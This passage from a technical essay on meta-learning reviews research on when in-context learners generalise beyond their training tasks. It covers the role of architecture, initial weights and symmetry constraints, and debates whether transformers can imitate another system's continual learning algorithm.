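Regression tasks all have the same form. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, looked for the same change in image classification. They made each task from the MNIST digits by multiplying every image by the same random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. The images then look like static, and images of sevens might be labelled "3". A transformer received labelled images one at a time and had to classify the next.

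With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them. It was accurate from the first image and didn't improve with more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, so its accuracy rose with more examples on those tasks but not on new ones. From 2¹³ (8,192) tasks upwards, it also learned new tasks, including ones made from other datasets.

Ten labels alone can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so 8,192 tasks are a tiny sample of the possible tasks. An engineer can design an architecture that treats the labels as interchangeable, but here an ordinary transformer learned this symmetry from the sample.

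The table gives accuracy on the 100th image, after 99 labelled examples, for learners meta-trained on MNIST tasks. Guessing would score about 10%. KMNIST contains Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
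| VSML (built-in symmetries) | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the transformer did as well as one meta-trained on clothing. Its low scores on photographs are weak evidence of how general it is, because gradient descent also needs more than 99 images to do well. When Kirsch and colleagues first ran the images through a network pretrained on photographs, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%.

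One possible reason that practice on scrambled digits helps with images of clothing is that random matrices of this kind roughly preserve the distances between images. A learner that compares a new image with the labelled ones would therefore do well on both. The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

The LSTM was trained on the same tasks but mostly failed to generalise, probably because it had too little memory. A transformer stores a record of every earlier item at every layer, while an LSTM has to fit everything it has learned about a task into a state of fixed size. When Kirsch and colleagues varied the size of this memory, different architectures with equal memory performed about equally well. Memory size predicted performance better than the number of weights did. Training on varied tasks can therefore produce a general learning method only in a network with enough working memory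 to run it.

Variety also made training harder. The loss barely moved for around 35,000 steps before it suddenly dropped, and this plateau got longer with more tasks. Some runs were still stuck after 50,000 steps. Using one fixed label order for part of every batch removed the plateau, apparently because the transformer could start by memorising something easy.

### Which way the tasks vary

The number of training tasks doesn't show how much they differ from each other. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that accounts for these differences. The learner is linear attention, a simplified transformer layer without the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into weights. It does linear regression on training tasks drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C_train, a matrix that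 records how much the tasks vary in each direction. The test tasks have covariance C_test.

For large problems, the error is the sum of two terms. One depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The other measures misalignment:

$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\big)$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and 𝒦 is a matrix computed from the training set-up. 𝒦 is large in directions where the training tasks vary little. Letey and colleagues proved this for large training sets and conjectured that it also holds for small ones.

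Replacing 𝒦 with the inverse of C_train gives a cruder measure that is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. Test tasks with the same variances score (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. If the test tasks instead have a variance of 2 in the first direction and none in the second, the score is 0.56, and if these are swapped, it is 5. If the training tasks didn't vary at all in the second direction, any test variance there would make the score infinite. The full formula avoids this by allowing for noise and for limited numbers of tasks and examples.

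A test on a two-layer transformer with softmax supports the formula outside the simplified model. Across test distributions, the transformer's error had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the misalignment term and 0.96 with the crude measure.

The formula also implies that error can rise as the number of training tasks grows, if the test tasks lie mostly in directions where the training tasks vary little. When there are few training tasks, it can be better to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks vary in, so training on the test distribution itself isn't always best.

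### Tasks between the training subspaces

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved that a learner can succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training. Suppose tasks are arrows in three-dimensional space, and every training task lies along either the north–south line or the east–west line on a floor. An arrow pointing north-east never appears in training, but it is a sum of training tasks, so it lies in their span, the set of all weighted sums of those tasks. An arrow pointing at the ceiling is outside the span.

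The theorem needs quite specific assumptions:

- Every task is a linear function, y = w·x plus noise of variance σ², with inputs from a standard normal distribution.
- Each training vector w comes, with equal probability, from one of two r-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other. Within its subspace it follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Together the subspaces have q = 2r dimensions, fewer than the whole space.
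- The learner is a single layer of linear attention at its exact training optimum.
- The tasks also have a small variance ε in every direction, which goes to zero first. Then the length of the training prompts goes to infinity, and after that the length of the test prompts.

Under these conditions, the squared error on test tasks at any angle between the two subspaces falls to σ², the unavoidable noise. If the test subspace instead tilts out of the span by an angle θ, the error is

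$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

however many examples the prompt contains.

The reason is simple enough to work through. This learner predicts x·Ac, where A is a fixed matrix that the outer loop has learned and c is the average of y_i x_i over the n examples in the prompt. In a long prompt, c is close to w. In a direction where the training tasks have variance s, the best A multiplies c by

$$a(s) = \frac{s}{(1+\tfrac1n)\,s + \tfrac{1}{n}(S+\sigma^2)}$$

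where S is the total variance over all directions. As n grows, a(s) approaches 1 wherever s is above zero, and it is exactly 0 where s is zero. The learner therefore keeps every direction in which the training tasks varied and deletes the rest. A north-east arrow passes through whole. An arrow that tilts towards the ceiling loses its upward part.

The order of the limits matters. If ε stayed above zero while the prompts grew, a(s) would approach 1 in every direction and the failure outside the span would disappear, but then no region would have zero probability.

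Linear attention succeeds here because it can't represent the rule that every training arrow lies on one line or the other, so the theorem only appears to contradict the view that meta-learning captures just its training tasks. Its matrix A depends only on the variances, so it would be the same if the training arrows had pointed in all directions across the floor. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the same tasks does use the rule, so on noisy data from a north-east arrow it would settle on one of the two lines and miss the rest of the arrow. With five-dimensional subspaces and an angle of 45°, that would add about 2.5 to its squared error, while linear attention adds nothing.

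The learner therefore got the directions from the training tasks and the ability to add them together from the model class. This is consistent with the narrow view, which allows for built-in structure, but it fits even better with the view that architecture fills the gaps.

Kwon and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-style transformer, which is not restricted to linear rules, using two five-dimensional subspaces in 20 dimensions, without noise. Its error approached zero between the subspaces and followed the formula outside them. The theorem doesn't explain this success, because a large enough transformer could have learned the either-or rule. In another test, each training task was a multiple of one of three cosine curves, and the transformer could then predict mixtures of all three. It could not do so after training on only one of the curves. Although the curves are not straight lines, every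 task is still a weighted sum of known curves.

*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which transformers learned to choose between function classes but had limited success with blends of them.

### Failures inside the span

Linear attention needs only some variation in each direction to generalise. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that ordinary transformers need much more. Each task was a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They trained transformers only on tasks within an angle φ of a chosen pole, then tested them on tasks from the whole sphere, with 50 examples per task.

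When φ was about 120° or more, the transformers did equally well on all tasks, including those near the opposite pole. They beat the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training region, which assigns zero probability to tasks outside it. At smaller angles, they did well inside the region and worse outside it. The threshold stayed near 120° for every number of dimensions tested, and for transformers with two, three and ten layers. Adding noise with variance 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135°.

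Even a small patch of a sphere contains vectors that span the whole space, so being in the span of the training tasks does not guarantee generalisation. The opposite pole is a clear example, because a task there is a training task with the sign of every target reversed. Linear attention would handle it perfectly, since reversing the targets reverses c and therefore the prediction. Transformers trained on smaller regions lacked this guarantee and failed. However, when examples were few, they predicted tasks like those they were trained on better than least squares did.

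Learners can also generalise poorly to tasks with larger coefficients than the training tasks. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1 and tested them on larger coefficients. Doubling the coefficients of a straight line gives another straight line, which is still in the span of the training tasks, and least squares fits all of these lines exactly. The table shows the transformers' mean squared error on straight lines. When the researchers trained on wider ranges of coefficients, they also widened the range of training inputs, but all the test inputs were between −1 and 1.

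| Range in training | Test coefficients up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Larger coefficients produce larger errors anyway, but the first transformer's error also rose relative to the size of the targets, from almost nothing to 0.65. Transformers trained on a wider range failed only at larger coefficients, but were less precise on small ones. With a training range of −100 to 100, the error exceeded 2,000 everywhere, although the huge targets also made training much harder.

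Multiplying all the targets by some factor multiplies the predictions of least squares by the same factor. When Naim and colleagues tested this on the transformer, its predictions grew by much less, so it was not running anything like least squares. Part of the cause is a normalisation step before the output, which limits how large the predictions can get. Retraining without that step removed the limit, but the error still grew. Researchers can set a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out steps of gradient descent, but as *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out, a model that can express a general algorithm may not learn it from data.

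### New functions, longer inputs and more noise

Polynomials of a higher degree than any in training lie outside the span of the training functions, because no sum of straight lines and parabolas makes a cubic. Naim and colleagues tried four training schedules, including one that raised the degree step by step, and higher degrees remained difficult under all of them. Training on non-consecutive degrees sometimes helped with the degrees in between. The comparison is somewhat hard to interpret because the transformers were trained on one degree after another and partly forgot the earlier ones.

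Training can also be too narrow in the length of its examples. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), recurrent language models trained on short passages made sharply worse predictions once a text exceeded the training length. Training on longer passages helped, and larger models needed longer ones. The effect of length also depends on the task. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) compares predicting the mean of a sequence with predicting its length. Longer inputs caused much more difficulty in predicting length, where the correct answer is also outside the range seen in training.

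A change in noise level can do less harm than deleting a direction, because more examples reduce its effect but don't restore the deleted direction. Ridge regression contains the training noise level as a fixed number, so a transformer that has learned it will fit noisier data too closely. For example, if a single slope has a prior variance of 1, the noise variance rises from 0.25 to 4, and the squared inputs add up to 4, the average squared error of the slope estimate is 0.89, compared with 0.50 for a learner that knows the new noise level. When the squared inputs add up to 100, the errors are 0.040 and 0.038.

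### What the span decides

These experiments rule out the strictest version of the narrow view, that a meta-trained network can only recognise its training tasks. Transformers trained on sufficiently varied tasks learn methods that work on new tasks too far from the training tasks for memorisation to explain. In regression, though, these new tasks lie between or around the training tasks, and differ from them in ways that the training tasks already differed from each other. Even then, success depends on how much the training tasks varied and how the architecture uses that variation.

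None of the regression experiments shows a learner recovering the part of a task that lies outside the span of its training tasks. Kwon and colleagues proved that linear attention can't do this, at least in the limit they studied. The transformer trained on digits that generalised to clothing is the best candidate for an exception, but nobody has defined the span of a set of image-classification tasks, so we can't tell whether the clothing was outside it. The random matrices may well have made the two datasets the same kind of problem.

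## Whether architecture or initial weights decide generalisation

A network's starting weights can hold an inductive bias, just as its architecture can. MAML does not change the architecture, yet after meta-training the network can reconstruct a sine wave from five points. If meta-learning could put any useful bias into any network's weights, the choice of architecture would hardly matter.

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) meta-trained 430 networks of four standard kinds: LSTMs, transformers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs). MLPs connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and have very few built-in assumptions about their input. CNNs slide the same small filters across an image, so they detect a pen stroke in much the same way wherever it appears.

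### The comparison of 430 networks

Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD, an extension of MAML that learns a step size for every weight as well as the starting weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L(\theta)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each weight's gradient by that weight's entry in α. Each network made one such update per task. For every architecture, the researchers tried 16 combinations of depth and width, picked the best after 10,000 rounds of meta-training, and trained it until it stopped improving. They did this with ten random seeds. They also trained the same designs in the ordinary way, from random weights, with up to 200 steps of AdamW. The spread in these networks' scores shows how much the architecture matters without meta-training.

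This set-up may exaggerate that spread, because the researchers chose each depth and width by how well the network meta-trained. It also tests the starting weights and the learned step sizes together, so the results can't be attributed to the weights alone.

One kind of task was to learn a rule such as "red and striped" from labelled examples. The networks received each of the 16 possible objects as an image or as four bits. With five examples, ordinary networks scored between 63.5% and 73.4% after 200 steps, depending on the architecture and the form of the input. Meta-trained networks scored between 82.3% and 85.8% after one step. With 15 examples, the range was 85.9–90.8% for ordinary networks and a narrower 95.5–96.5% for meta-trained networks.

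The test rules came from the training distribution, so we would expect this result from the Bayesian argument that all well-trained learners approach the same optimum, whatever their architecture. Agreement between architectures therefore suggests that meta-training worked, but it doesn't show what the learners will do on other tasks.

### Remainders and alphabets

The second kind of task was modular arithmetic. The learner sees noisy examples of the remainder when a whole number from 0 to 99 is divided by a hidden modulus, and must predict the remainder for other numbers. In one version, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd moduli up to 39 and tested on even moduli up to 40. In the other, they meta-trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40. The table gives the mean squared error on test moduli for networks that received the numbers as images, with 20 examples per task.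 The ordinary networks took ten training steps from random weights, because more steps led to overfitting.

| Architecture | Even moduli, ordinary | Even moduli, meta-trained | Moduli 21–40, ordinary | Moduli 21–40, meta-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.1 | 0.98 | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| CNN | 35.4 | 1.21 | 55.9 | 65.6 |
| LSTM | 12.6 | 0.87 | 57.6 | 89.4 |
| Transformer | 8.8 | 2.48 | 49.5 | 79.6 |

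On even moduli, which lie between the training moduli, meta-training removed most of the differences between architectures. On moduli 21 to 40, every meta-trained architecture had an error above 50, however many examples it saw. In all 21 combinations of architecture, input form and number of examples, the meta-trained networks did worse on these moduli than the same designs trained from random weights for ten ordinary steps. When the examples covered all 100 numbers, even one ordinary step from random weights gave better results than meta-training.

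Plots of one LSTM's predictions suggest why. It fitted curves like those of the training moduli even when the examples clearly indicated a different modulus, much as the two-coin learner settles on 0.7 when the coin's bias is 0.95. LSTMs fitted the training moduli best and did worst on the distant ones, so the architectures, which had become very similar within the training distribution, differed again outside it.

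Bencomo and colleagues also report that architectures that learn well from random weights tend to perform better after meta-training. In modular arithmetic, LSTMs fit this pattern but transformers don't. With images and 20 examples, transformers had the lowest error on even moduli before meta-training and the highest after it.

The third kind of task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each task was to tell 20 characters apart after five examples of each, and guessing would score 5%. The test characters came from 20 alphabets that the networks had not trained on.

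| Architecture | Ordinary, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only | Meta-trained on Asian alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% | 61.4% |

Meta-training narrowed the gap between the CNN and the transformer from about 62 points to 5, but the LSTM stayed far behind. The CNN also lost the least accuracy with a narrower training set. When that set contained only ancient alphabets, the CNN kept 95% of its accuracy, while the transformer kept 62%.

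Training on just five European alphabets did almost no harm, so the number of alphabets can't explain these losses. However, the MLP and the transformer each scored the same, to three decimal places, with European alphabets as with all 30. That is odd for networks trained on different data, so the European result needs checking.

Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a learner must generalise far beyond its training tasks. They suggest that meta-learning may be a "blind" optimisation process and that architecture could supply what the training tasks lack. The CNN's results on alphabets support this. But new alphabets are still handwriting, and the CNN failed on the distant moduli, as the others did.

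### What the starting weights contain

Networks that behave alike after meta-training can still differ internally. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) used MAML to train transformers and LSTMs to learn simple sequence generators, such as one that alternates 5 and 42. Transformers with random initial weights scored 0.062 out of 1 for matching the target sequences after five updates, while those with meta-trained initial weights scored 1.00 after one update.

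The researchers then treated each adapted network's full list of weights as a vector. They took the weights for alternating 1 and 5, added those for 2 and 6, and subtracted those for 2 and 5. The resulting network could alternate 1 and 6, although it had never been trained on that sequence. The same arithmetic gave an average score of 1.00 across 100 such combinations.

In a harder family, the sequences had two parts whose lengths varied. For all ten transformers, the arithmetic worked when Tenenbaum and McCoy described each sequence by the length of its first part and its total length. That description worked for only three of the ten LSTMs. For another five, the arithmetic worked with the lengths of the two parts, and for the remaining two, neither description worked. The architecture therefore influenced how the networks did what the training tasks required. This could matter on unfamiliar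 tasks, but the experiments tested only sequences from the training family.

### A bottleneck for hidden variables

Perhaps standard architectures fail because they can take shortcuts. In linear regression, a learner could work out the hidden slope from the examples and apply it to any input. It could instead compare the new input with the examples and blend the answers of the closest ones, which works only near those examples. Transformers can easily take this shortcut because attention compares items with each other.

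Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, built a transformer that can't take this shortcut. One part compresses the examples into a short, fixed-length vector. A separate part predicts the output from only that vector and the new input. If the task depends on a few hidden variables, such as a slope, the vector has to encode them. The researchers compared this design with a standard transformer that had the same number of weights.

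The regression and classification tests used inputs spread three times as widely as in training. The reasoning tests, including a pattern-completion test used to measure IQ, used new combinations of familiar rules. The bottleneck gave no general advantage. In regression, every model did much worse on the wider inputs, though the standard transformer's performance fell slightly less. On the other tasks, both designs generalised fairly well.

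In most tasks, though, a simple linear readout could recover the true hidden variables from the bottleneck's vector. Rewarding the network during training for representing them made almost no difference. But when Mittal and colleagues replaced the learned prediction part with the true formula, such as slope times input, the models generalised much better and solved most of the tasks. The main exception was a task in which the hidden variables were the weights of another neural network, which were probably too hard to infer from the examples.

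So the problem was in the part that comes after the bottleneck and turns hidden variables into predictions. Like the sine-wave learner that cut off every prediction above 5, this part could be accurate throughout training and still go wrong on larger inputs. The bottleneck controls what information reaches the prediction part, but not how that part handles an unfamiliar input. The true formula, slope times input, constrains the prediction for any input because it is linear everywhere. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the prediction part needs strong inductive biases of its own.

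### Leanings and exact constraints

An architecture can affect generalisation by making some solutions easier to reach than others. The bottleneck, for example, makes a transformer more likely to use hidden variables sensibly, but training can override this tendency. An architecture can also impose an exact constraint, such as the shared update rule in VSML, which treats all inputs alike. An exact constraint holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove it.

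The coin example shows how training can override a preference. If every training coin has a bias of 0.7, treating heads and tails alike adds about 0.7 nats to a learner's loss on each 1,000-flip sequence. Suppose a designer adds a one-off penalty of 100 nats to the total training loss if the network breaks this symmetry. After about 145 sequences, breaking the symmetry reduces the total loss by more than the penalty adds, so the outer loop will favour breaking it, whereas the exact constraint would still hold after a million sequences.

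In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that soft inductive biases are usually better than built-in constraints, because symmetries in the world are rarely exact and a flexible model can learn the exceptions. Wilson cites experiments on molecules in which a network with a soft bias towards rotation symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in, and became almost perfectly symmetric after training on a little data. When the symmetry was only approximate, the flexible network did much better.

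Those molecules do obey the symmetry, so training reinforced the leaning. A meta-learner's training tasks may show the symmetry relevant to unfamiliar tasks only in part, or not at all. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied the partial case with ordinary supervised training. They trained networks on nine digits at eight rotations, and on the remaining digit at every rotation except upright. MLPs, CNNs and vision transformers were all much less accurate on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images. More than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more finely spaced rotations did, because the missing view then looked more like its neighbours.

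A network may learn a symmetry incompletely even when every training task has it. TabPFN is a transformer that learns to classify rows of a table in context, and the numbering of the classes shouldn't affect its answers. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) reports that training slowly reduced how much the numbering affected TabPFN's answers, but that the model was still not close to symmetric at the end, especially with many classes.

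Standard architectures also have fewer exact constraints than people often assume. A network is translation-equivariant if shifting the image shifts the output. Wilson notes that CNNs break this property in practice because of how they sample images, despite textbook descriptions, and that trained vision transformers can come closer to it. The CNNs in the 430-network study also ended in fully connected layers, which can treat each position differently.

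These results are a good reason not to rely on a standard architecture's inductive biases for tasks far from the training tasks. But they don't refute the stronger part of the architectural view, which concerns exact constraints. None of the 430 networks had a constraint relating moduli above 20 to those below. In the bottleneck study, only the models with the true formula had an exact constraint that fitted the wider inputs, and only they improved.

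### Testing a constraint that matches the shift

A fair test would train two learners on the same tasks and test them on the same distant tasks, but only one learner would have a built-in constraint known to match the difference between the training and test tasks. Researchers have done something close to this with neural processes, meta-learners that see a few points on a curve, predict the rest, and estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

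Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, compared several neural processes, including a transformer with exact translation equivariance and one without. The two transformers performed almost equally on three kinds of random curve within the training range, with average log-likelihoods (higher is better) of 0.25 and 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04, and −0.46 and −0.47. But when the researchers shifted the inputs, models without exact equivariance got much worse, while those with it remained stable. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) shows a similar result. A plain neural process trained on inputs from −2 to 2 broke down beyond that range, while a translation-equivariant one continued to fit the curve closely.

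Ashman, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes*, proved a limit on how much accuracy such a learner can lose. Suppose the learner and the ideal predictor are both translation-equivariant, and both have only local dependencies, with a range set by a distance R. If their predictions differ by a KL divergence of at most ε on an interval of length 2R, then on an interval of length M they differ by at most

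$$\lceil 2M/R \rceil\,\varepsilon$$

With R = 2 and M = 100, the limit is 100ε. The ideal predictor is translation-equivariant only if the curves have the same statistics everywhere, so the guarantee depends on the curves meeting that condition.

Modular arithmetic would allow a similar test on the kind of task that defeated all four standard architectures. Doubling a number and its modulus doubles the remainder: 23 leaves 8 when divided by 15, and 46 leaves 16 when divided by 30. A scaling constraint like the one for the sine waves, applied here to inputs as well as targets, would therefore let a learner that has mastered modulus 15 handle modulus 30. An engineer could build this into any network h by rescaling the data D before it goes in and the prediction after it comes out:

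$$f(x, D) = s(D)\; h\big(x/s(D),\; D/s(D)\big)$$

Here s(D) is the typical size of the targets, measured by their root mean square. The constraint holds whatever h has learned.

The experiment would use training tasks with moduli between 1 and 20, including fractions, and inputs up to 100 given as plain numbers. The test tasks would be training tasks with the modulus, inputs and noise doubled, which gives moduli up to 40. The experiment would compare four versions of the same network: one with no constraint, one with exact scaling, one with a penalty for departing from exact scaling, and one with an exact but irrelevant symmetry, such as reversing its predictions when the targets change sign.

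If a network scales exactly, doubling a task multiplies its squared error by four, so its error on doubled tasks can be calculated from its training error. A training error of 0.3 would become 1.2, compared with more than 50 for the standard networks. It is not known whether such a network could still reach 0.3, because a constraint can make training harder. Mohseni and colleagues found that transformers failed to learn sawtooth waves, the shape that modular arithmetic produces, with or without translation equivariance.

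The other three versions would show whether the constraint has to be exact. If the unconstrained network also succeeded, the earlier failures probably came from presenting numbers as images or bits. If the penalised network did as well as the exact one, Wilson's case for leanings would extend to unfamiliar tasks. If the architectural view is right, only exact scaling will work, and it will stop helping when the test curves have a new shape, such as a triangular wave.

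A further test could keep the inputs below 100, as Bencomo and colleagues did. The constraint would then match the functions but not the spacing of the examples, a situation closer to what engineers face. *The Symmetry Budget* (2026) analyses the related problem of data that only roughly obey a cyclic symmetry. In its general case, full equivariance is best below a critical number of samples and no constraint is best above it, although partial symmetry can be best when the departures from symmetry follow a pattern. An engineer who gets more data from the training distribution might therefore drop a constraint that is still needed for the distant tasks.

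## Whether a trained network can take over another system's learning algorithm

In the experiments so far, the outer loop had to discover a way of learning, but it could instead copy one that already works. Engineers could record another learner from its first attempts to its last and train a network to predict what it did at each point. The network might then pick up how that learner improves and apply the same method to new problems.

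If a trained network could take over another system's learning algorithm, the limits of its training tasks would matter less, because it could copy an existing general learning method such as gradient descent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that transformers will not do this in practice.

### The Breakout example

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a system from 2013 that learned Atari games from scratch. It estimates how much reward each possible move will bring in the long run, a quantity written Q. After each move it compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the next screen, and changes its weights to reduce the difference:

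$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here s is the screen, a the move, r the reward, s′ the next screen, and γ the weight on later rewards.

Suppose a transformer is trained to predict a Q-network's next move in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The training data covers a million iterations, from random play to skilled play. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays by making the move it predicts is most likely. The Q-network would go on improving if it kept running. Byrnes says the transformer would not improve over the next ten million moves until it played in ways absent from its training data, even if its input could hold all ten million moves.

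The claim concerns what Byrnes calls "real" continual learning, which is more than keeping track of new facts. AlphaZero learned this way over millions of games of chess and Go against itself, and people do so over a twenty-year career. Both build on what they have already learned and discover things that nobody showed them. Byrnes thinks that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. A language model might imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a known subject, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to extend it to an unknown subject.

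Byrnes adds that the argument isn't meant to show that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

### Whether the candidates include the teacher

Byrnes's main reason is that training can only select among the forward passes a transformer can perform, where a forward pass is one run of the input through its layers. Solomonoff induction considers every program, so it would eventually find the Q-network itself, including its update rule. Training a transformer selects whichever forward pass best predicts the Q-network's moves. Byrnes doubts that any practical forward pass contains a different network, with its own weights and update rule, running for millions of steps. Similarly, the two-coin learner could not identify the 0.95 coin from any amount of data, because that coin was not among the possibilities it considered.

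The AI researcher Cole Wyeth replied that imitation can work if the right learner is among the candidates. In the one-weight model from earlier, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor that depends on the step size. If the teacher's error falls from 8 to 6 in one step, a student whose candidates are gradient descent with every possible step size can infer that the factor is 0.75. If the record ends after ten steps, with the error at 0.45, this student can continue gradient descent on its own and reduce the error to 0.025 by step twenty. A student that can only reproduce the kind of behaviour in the record stays near 0.45.

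Byrnes accepts in principle that if somebody writes down a family of continual learning algorithms that includes the teacher, imitation can find the right member. He and Wyeth disagree about what to call the result. Byrnes had written that anyone who runs such a learner, with real weight updates, is no longer doing imitation learning, and Wyeth answers that imitation selected the learner. The more important question is who supplies the family. In Wyeth's version, the student has something like weights that change as it works, and either a designer provides these or the student's activations have to be rich enough to stand in for them. Wyeth's reply is therefore a case of the architectural view, in which the designer provides what the training data can't.

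VSML, the network with a tiny LSTM on every connection, shows on a small scale that a network with fixed weights can take over another system's learning algorithm. Its shared rule learned to copy backpropagation on images of digits and then worked on images of clothing. But VSML had two advantages over Byrnes's transformer. Its designers had given each connection a memory suited to storing a changing weight, and its training data included the weight updates themselves, whereas the transformer's data contains only screens, moves and rewards.

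### How many bits the outer loop supplies

Byrnes's second reason is that searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that researchers mostly use it to set a few numbers in an algorithm that people wrote. Even the ambitious searches choose among roughly 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or 100 bits of design, and the source code of a learning algorithm contains far more than that.

Byrnes had made this argument earlier about a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and others for the loss function of a reinforcement-learning agent. Byrnes counted at most 2¹⁰⁴ candidates in the search space. One of the searches rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the kind of update that Q-networks use, but the designers had chosen a search language that could express it. Humans wrote the rest of the agent's code.

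This argument is strong against searches that learn only from scores. Finding out which of two candidates did better gives at most one bit of information, and each comparison may require training two agents from scratch.

This argument is much weaker against imitation by gradient descent. Breakout has four moves, so each recorded move carries up to two bits, and a record of a million moves carries up to two million. VSML's rule has about 2,400 numbers, or 38,400 bits if each takes 16. Many different settings would probably work equally well, so the outer loop needed to find far fewer bits than that. But it plainly wasn't limited to choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ options.

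The trouble with the Breakout record is that nearly all of its information is about which moves suit which screens. It reflects the update rule only indirectly, through how the choice of moves changes over thousands of games, and a student can predict most moves well without learning what causes the change. More records from the same game would add information about which moves suit which screens much faster than information about the update rule.

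### Serial depth

Several people who find Byrnes's conclusion convincing think the limit comes from the transformer itself, not from imitation. They point to its serial depth, the number of operations it can perform one after another before it has to produce an output.

Take a number, square it, add 1, keep the last three digits, and repeat. Starting from 2, this gives 5, 26, 677, 330, 901 and 802. If each layer of a transformer can do one round, a two-layer transformer gets only as far as 26 in one pass. A longer prompt doesn't help, because the extra positions let it do more calculations in parallel, but each round needs the result of the previous one. If the transformer outputs 26, however, that number becomes part of its next input, so a second pass reaches 330 and a third reaches 802.

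Shortcuts can get around the limit. A network could memorise where each of the 1,000 possible three-digit starting points ends up after six rounds, though no table would be big enough for hundred-digit numbers. Gradient descent also has shortcuts in simple cases. On the one-weight model, each step multiplies the error by the same factor, so a network could work out the effect of a million steps by raising that factor to the millionth power. Such shortcuts are also why transformers can do well at linear regression without going through the steps of any slow learning process.

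Nobody knows of such a shortcut for a Q-network. Each update depends on the current weights, which also determine the moves and therefore the screens used in later updates. Even if a 100-layer transformer could perform one update per layer, it would perform only 100 in a forward pass, while Byrnes's example involves millions.

A recurrent network avoids the fixed limit because it passes its state from each step to the next, so its serial depth grows with the length of its input. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle store another network's billion weights and update them as it reads. But he doubts that training would find this solution, and expects that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learner. Kirsch is much more hopeful about such systems but also sees a practical obstacle, which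 is that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of inputs. Over that length, recurrent networks may accumulate errors, and the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the length.

### Written reasoning and the linear algebra test

Written reasoning lifts the limit in the same way that writing down 26 did. Models that reason at length before answering run thousands of passes, and each pass can start from what the earlier ones wrote. Defenders of this approach argue that it makes continual learning plausible without changing the weights.

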